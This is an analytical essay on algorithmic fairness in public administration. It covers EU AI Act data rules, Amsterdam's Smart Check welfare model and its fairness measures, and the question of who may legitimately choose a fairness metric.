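When a data set leaves people out, collecting more data about them to correct this can harm them. In 2019 the New York *Daily News* reported that contractors working for Google, which wanted its phones to recognise darker-skinned faces, had offered homeless people in Atlanta $5 gift cards to have their faces scanned. Some of the workers said their managers had told them to hide the purpose. A phone that recognises everyone is better than one that doesn't, but the people who supplied the faces bore a burden that most of the phone's buyers did not.

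Being in the data can also make people targets. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme, first reported by the Associated Press, in which software searches records from licence-plate cameras for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags cars for officers to stop. Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens' Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units To Find Drivers* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security has used financial records for a similar purpose. Putting cameras in more places would make the driving records more representative, but it would also expose more innocent drivers to being stopped.

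Chasalow and Levy mention a 2019 workshop on these issues titled "Please Don't Include Us". They also warn that arguments about how to improve a data set can distract people from asking whether anyone should build the system. But being left out can also be harmful, as with Mexico's poor official records of the killings of women.

Letting people refuse protects them but makes the data less representative. If half of the 100 minority members in the proportional sample declined to take part, the standard error for their group would rise from 5 points to about 7. The estimate could also be biased, because the people with most to fear from officials might be the most likely to refuse. Weighting the remaining answers would correct this only if those who refused resembled those who took part. An organisation that wants representative data therefore has a practical as well as a moral reason to give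 people grounds to trust it.

### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to use representative data to train and test "high-risk" AI systems. These systems include many used in policing, recruitment and decisions about public benefits.

These data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. They must have appropriate statistical properties, including for the people or groups on whom the system will be used. Developers must also consider the place and setting where the system will operate, and examine the data for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination. The 2024 text let them process sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

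These rules exclude some poor choices. A company that trained benefits software only on claims from Helsinki and then sold it to Lisbon would have to explain why the data suited Lisbon. Developers must also state what they assume the data measure and represent, which should make it harder to treat a record of past inspections as a record of all errors.

Article 10 does not identify a single reference population. For the benefits office, it could be last year's applicants, the people likely to apply next year or everyone entitled to the benefit. The developer has to choose based on the system's intended purpose, which the developer also defines. The word "sufficiently" leaves open how much error is acceptable for each group, so the 900/100 and 500/500 samples could both qualify. This flexibility is reasonable because a single formula would suit some systems badly, but it means a developer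 can't defend a data set just by saying it complies with Article 10. An auditor would need to know whom the data are supposed to represent, and why.

These duties do not yet apply. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted changes to the Act as part of the Digital Omnibus package. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the changes delay the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as benefits software, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, but leave the data governance duties unchanged. The rules for other high-risk systems apply from August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the EU has only given itself more time.

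## Who should choose the metric

Article 10 leaves developers to decide whom their data should represent, and the benefits office still has to decide how many needless checks are as bad as one missed error. If evidence can't settle such questions, a legitimate way of deciding them might give people the reason to accept the answers that neutrality was supposed to provide. A claimant who disliked the office's choice could then at least accept that the right people had made it. Smart Check, Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system for checking welfare applications, shows how hard it is to agree on who those people are.

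### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

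Officials knew what could go wrong. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 after it had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents.

Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so it reflected what the city's staff had considered worth investigating. The city admitted that the labels from those investigations were open to interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

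### Four ways to count wrongful suspicion

The designers then had to define bias. The table shows how the first model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures that Lighthouse Reports calculated.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Among flagged applicants, share wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Among all applicants, share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
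| Among applicants with nothing to investigate, share wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the second because it thought that measure gave too much weight to the model's efficiency. By the second measure, the model was harder on Dutch applicants, so officials who preferred that measure would have tried to correct the model in the opposite direction.

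The city's choice of the third measure over the fourth, the false positive rate, also mattered. The figures imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch figure on the third measure to 13.7%, the same as the Dutch one, non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged (13.7/40.3), compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts. Equalising the third measure spreads wrongful flags evenly over everyone who applies, while the false positive rate compares only people who should not have been flagged. Officials could defend either measure, but not on statistical grounds alone.

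### The pilot

When the city tested the first model in 2022, it wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities at almost twice the rate of people with Western ones, and men more often than women. The city compared this with its caseworkers' record, a check few organisations make, and found that caseworkers showed roughly the reverse pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

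The data scientists responded by reweighting the training data. They gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones among past cases that had deserved investigation, and did the opposite among cases that had not. The model therefore learned a weaker link between suspicion and the traits that non-Western applicants shared. The gap between the two nationality groups almost disappeared on the city's chosen measure. But the gap in how often a flag was wrong grew, as one would expect from the fairness theorems. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants also grew.

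In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The model was biased again, this time against Dutch nationals and women. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased while the chance of finding a real problem barely changed. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city had therefore probably set the threshold too low. Raising it could have reduced the number of flags, but it is harder to explain why the bias changed direction.

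The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts may disagree partly because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

The pilot was also small for measuring bias. Suppose it had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike. The pilot therefore gave the city good reason to doubt that it had removed bias, but weaker evidence that the model was now biased in the other direction.

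### Who had a say

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, first heard about Smart Check in late 2021 and asked the city to stop in March 2022. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing so much personal data, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without democratic control. In response, the designers removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

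The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had set for the pilot to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, told reporters that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The council held a technical session on how Smart Check worked in March 2024 and endorsed his decision in April.

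Elected politicians made the final decision, but officials and data scientists had chosen the goal, the target variable and the measure of fairness years earlier. IJmker thought the many protocols had obscured political questions the city had never settled, such as what counts as bias and when profiling is justified.

### Being right and being entitled to decide

Suppose a woman is much better with money than her friend, who spends impulsively. She would make better decisions about his savings than he does, but this doesn't entitle her to make them. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) uses an example like this to separate who may hold power from how they should use it and for what ends. Accuracy and fairness concern how people use power, so even if Smart Check had been perfectly accurate and fair, that would not have shown who was entitled to choose its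 metric.

Good results still matter, and Stone and Mittelstadt accept that even apartheid South Africa's illegitimate government was justified in enforcing its law against murder. They also don't think every new system needs fresh authorisation, because an organisation may already have the power it is using. Amsterdam already had the power to investigate applications, but it is harder to say whether that included the power to decide how to distribute wrongful investigations among groups.

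Consent can't settle who should choose the metric, because people who need welfare have nowhere else to apply. Public reason is also of limited use because it seldom selects a single metric, as in the benefits office's choice between B and C. Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation. They argue that some limits on freedom are unavoidable when people live together, and that the real objection to power is that it lets some people decide for others. Democracy meets this objection by giving everyone equal influence.

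### Elected bodies

If elected representatives don't choose the goal, somebody less accountable will. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, describe the Silicon Valley Triage Tool, which predicts which homeless people will cost public services the most over the next year so that Santa Clara County can house them first. This may be a sensible policy, but it could pass over young people who cost little now and will suffer for longer. Unless officials have already decided who should come first, the tool's builders make policy when they pick the target variable. Narayanan adds that technologists in the public sector have no proper authority to make such choices, and that when nobody has specified the goals, the most persistent party may get its preferred goals adopted.

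One objection is that politicians lack the time and knowledge to choose between fairness metrics. In 2018 New York City set up an expert task force to recommend rules for automated decision systems, and its members spent months failing to agree on what such a system was, including whether an Excel spreadsheet could count. If experts struggled with the definition, councillors might struggle as much with measures such as false positive shares.

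But the task force also struggled because the city was reluctant to give it data on the systems already in use, which kept the debate abstract. Councillors can compare a formula's results without knowing how to derive it. Amsterdam could have shown its council the table of four measures in 2022 and asked which gap mattered most, the kind of comparison Lindblom had in mind.

Equal votes may also do little to protect a minority. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, and other voters may care more about saving money than about sparing recipients needless home visits. Anti-discrimination laws partly limit what a majority can do, but they leave many choices open, including the choice between the last two rows of the table.

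Different electorates can also reach different answers. Liu and colleagues report that New Jersey adopted algorithmic risk scores for pretrial release decisions, while California's voters rejected a similar proposal. Both decisions could be legitimate, but we can't tell from the votes which state was right about the scores.

### Accountable experts

Only people with technical skills could have discovered that Smart Check's first model was biased, or that correcting it for nationality had made it worse for parents. This is a good reason to give experts a large role. Leaving the choice entirely to them is harder to justify, because knowing how many people a threshold will harm doesn't entitle someone to decide that the harm is acceptable.

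Supporters of expert control can reply that democracies often delegate decisions. A council could set a limit on wrongful investigations, let its analysts choose the method, and dismiss them if they ignored the limit. The experts' authority would then come from the council. This works if the instructions are specific enough that the council can tell whether the analysts followed them. "Make it fair" is too vague, since Smart Check's designers could have claimed to follow it whichever of the four measures they chose.

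Experts also disagree. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, thought Smart Check was fundamentally a bad idea despite its use of everything in the "responsible-AI tool kit". He warned that correcting for nationality would not protect migrant women in particular, or migrant women in certain postcodes. In November 2023 he advised the city to stop, because it had not shown that the system was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. A city that says it will follow expert advice still has to decide which experts to ask, and whether to ask them how to improve the system or whether it should exist.

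Delegation can also hide who is responsible. When Stanford Medical Center's vaccine rules put senior administrators ahead of frontline staff during the Covid-19 pandemic, its personnel blamed a "very complex algorithm". Levy and colleagues point out that the algorithm had correctly followed the rules that people at the hospital gave it.

### The people affected

Benefit recipients know things that a data scientist may not, such as how long a family can manage while investigators hold up a payment. They also suffer the consequences of mistakes. The Participation Council improved Smart Check despite opposing it. One of the council's main worries, that the system might discriminate, turned out to be reasonable.

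Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved the project, because its members were too afraid of another scandal. The members had a stake in the decision, but so did the city, which expected to save money. A stake may bias a group's judgment, which is a reason not to give that group the only vote, but it doesn't justify ignoring the group. A more serious worry is that 15 people, some of them professional advocates, may not speak for 35,000.

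Participants may also disagree, and the result can depend on how their views are combined. Suppose the benefits office asks nine claimants how many needless checks are as bad as one missed error. Four say 1, three say 4 and two say 20. By the earlier calculation, the first group should prefer System A, the second System C and the third System B.

| How the office combines the answers | Result | System chosen |
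|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 1 | A |
| Median (the middle answer) | 4 | C |
| Average | 6.2 | B |

Each method sounds fair, but they select different systems. The average gives extra influence to the two people with extreme views, who might have exaggerated to get their way or might have suffered most from missed errors, while the median ignores how extreme their views are. The difficulty is general. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no way to combine individual rankings into a group ranking can always meet a short list of modest-looking conditions, one of which is that no single person dictates the result.

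The office could reply that some methods are better than others. In head-to-head votes, System C would beat A by five votes to four and B by seven to two, which is a good argument for C. The claimants could also agree on a method before they knew whose preference it would favour. This would prevent officials from picking one afterwards to get the result they wanted, although the method still wouldn't be neutral. Elections and expert panels have the same problem, so it is not a reason to exclude claimants in particular.

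In Amsterdam, the council's lack of power mattered more than how views were combined. The council could advise but not refuse, and the city abolished it in 2024. Officials can learn a lot from a body without a veto, but they can't easily claim that its members authorised a project those members had asked the city to stop.

### Declining to build

Choosing a metric carefully may also be a distraction if nobody should build the system. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, criticise systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and then make decisions about them on that basis. They argue that people should presume such systems illegitimate until developers have answered seven objections:

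- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions.
- The target variable may not match the real goal.
- The training data may not resemble the people the system will judge.
- Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately.
- Technical adjustments can't remove the injustices behind unequal performance.
- Proper appeals are expensive and use up the promised savings.
- People change their behaviour to suit the system.

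They looked for these flaws in eight important systems, including COMPAS and Allegheny County's screening tool, and found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in every system. This is a good reason to question developers closely, but weaker evidence that such systems do more harm than the alternatives, because many of the 56 findings rest on partial evidence or on research into similar systems, and a flaw can be minor.

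Wang and colleagues imagine a state that gives driving licences only to teenagers with a low predicted risk of crashing, to show how strange prediction can look where people aren't used to it. In their example, wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so poorer teenagers are less likely to get licences and some families move house to get a better score. The example is persuasive partly because the state already has a driving test, which measures safe driving more directly. A benefits office has no similar test other than checking the application.

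Smart Check learned from investigators' past judgements about which applications deserved attention. It therefore only partly fits the definition used by Wang and colleagues, who treat imitating human judgement as a separate category. Their objections about data, appeals and unequal performance still apply to it.

The main objection to rejecting an algorithm is that the process it would replace may be just as bad. When Amsterdam stopped the pilot, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than staff. The city promised a report on caseworker bias but, as of June 2025, had postponed it several times.

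Opponents of the system can reply that rejecting biased software doesn't mean accepting biased caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said its members had always considered the existing process discriminatory. Software can also apply one mistake to every applicant, whereas caseworkers make different mistakes. But this consistency makes software's bias easier to measure, and the city learned about its caseworkers' bias only because it was testing a model. That finding was a strong reason to reform the old process. The city stopped the pilot without doing so, which left a known problem in place.

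Wang and colleagues suggest alternatives including simple published rules, more resources so that fewer people miss out, and partial lotteries among those who meet a minimum standard. For investigations, a lottery would be even-handed but inefficient. The benefits office would have to check about 800 of its 1,000 applications at random to find as many errors as System B, and 776 of those checked would be sound, compared with 76 under System B. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which treated applicants alike but intruded on all of them.

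De Zwart proposed using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied instead. Its mistakes would probably do less harm, as in the Hello Baby programme. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker and a colleague thought the city could have spent the money on staff to make personal contact with residents. These proposals raise the question of whether finding errors was the best use of the money, which a comparison between Smart Check and the caseworkers leaves out.

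### When governments fix the metric

Lawmakers can also choose a metric for everyone. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit before using automated tools to screen candidates. The audit must report an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the women's ratio is 0.75. A tool that picked candidates at random would score close to 1. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law requires employers only to publish the ratio and sets no minimum.

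The EU's AI Act leaves more of the choice to developers. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and developers to state in the instructions that level and the metrics they used, but it does not specify which metrics to use. The vendor of System A could advertise its 97% accuracy, although a regulator could object that this is not an appropriate level for a system that is meant to find errors and finds none. Like Article 10, Article 15 does not yet apply to benefits software.

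The US federal government has been moving away from disparate impact as a metric. A rule has a disparate impact if it treats everyone alike on paper but harms one group more than others, and US law has long allowed some claims against such rules when the organisation can't justify them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows, arguing that it pushes employers to consider race and undermines equal treatment. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

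Removing the metric is as much a value judgement as adopting it, because it puts even-handed treatment ahead of neutral effects. Trump was elected, but so was the Congress that wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and a president can't repeal that law by order. Rejected applicants can still sue. Under city rules, an employer in New York may also have to publish a ratio that federal agencies have orders not to act on.
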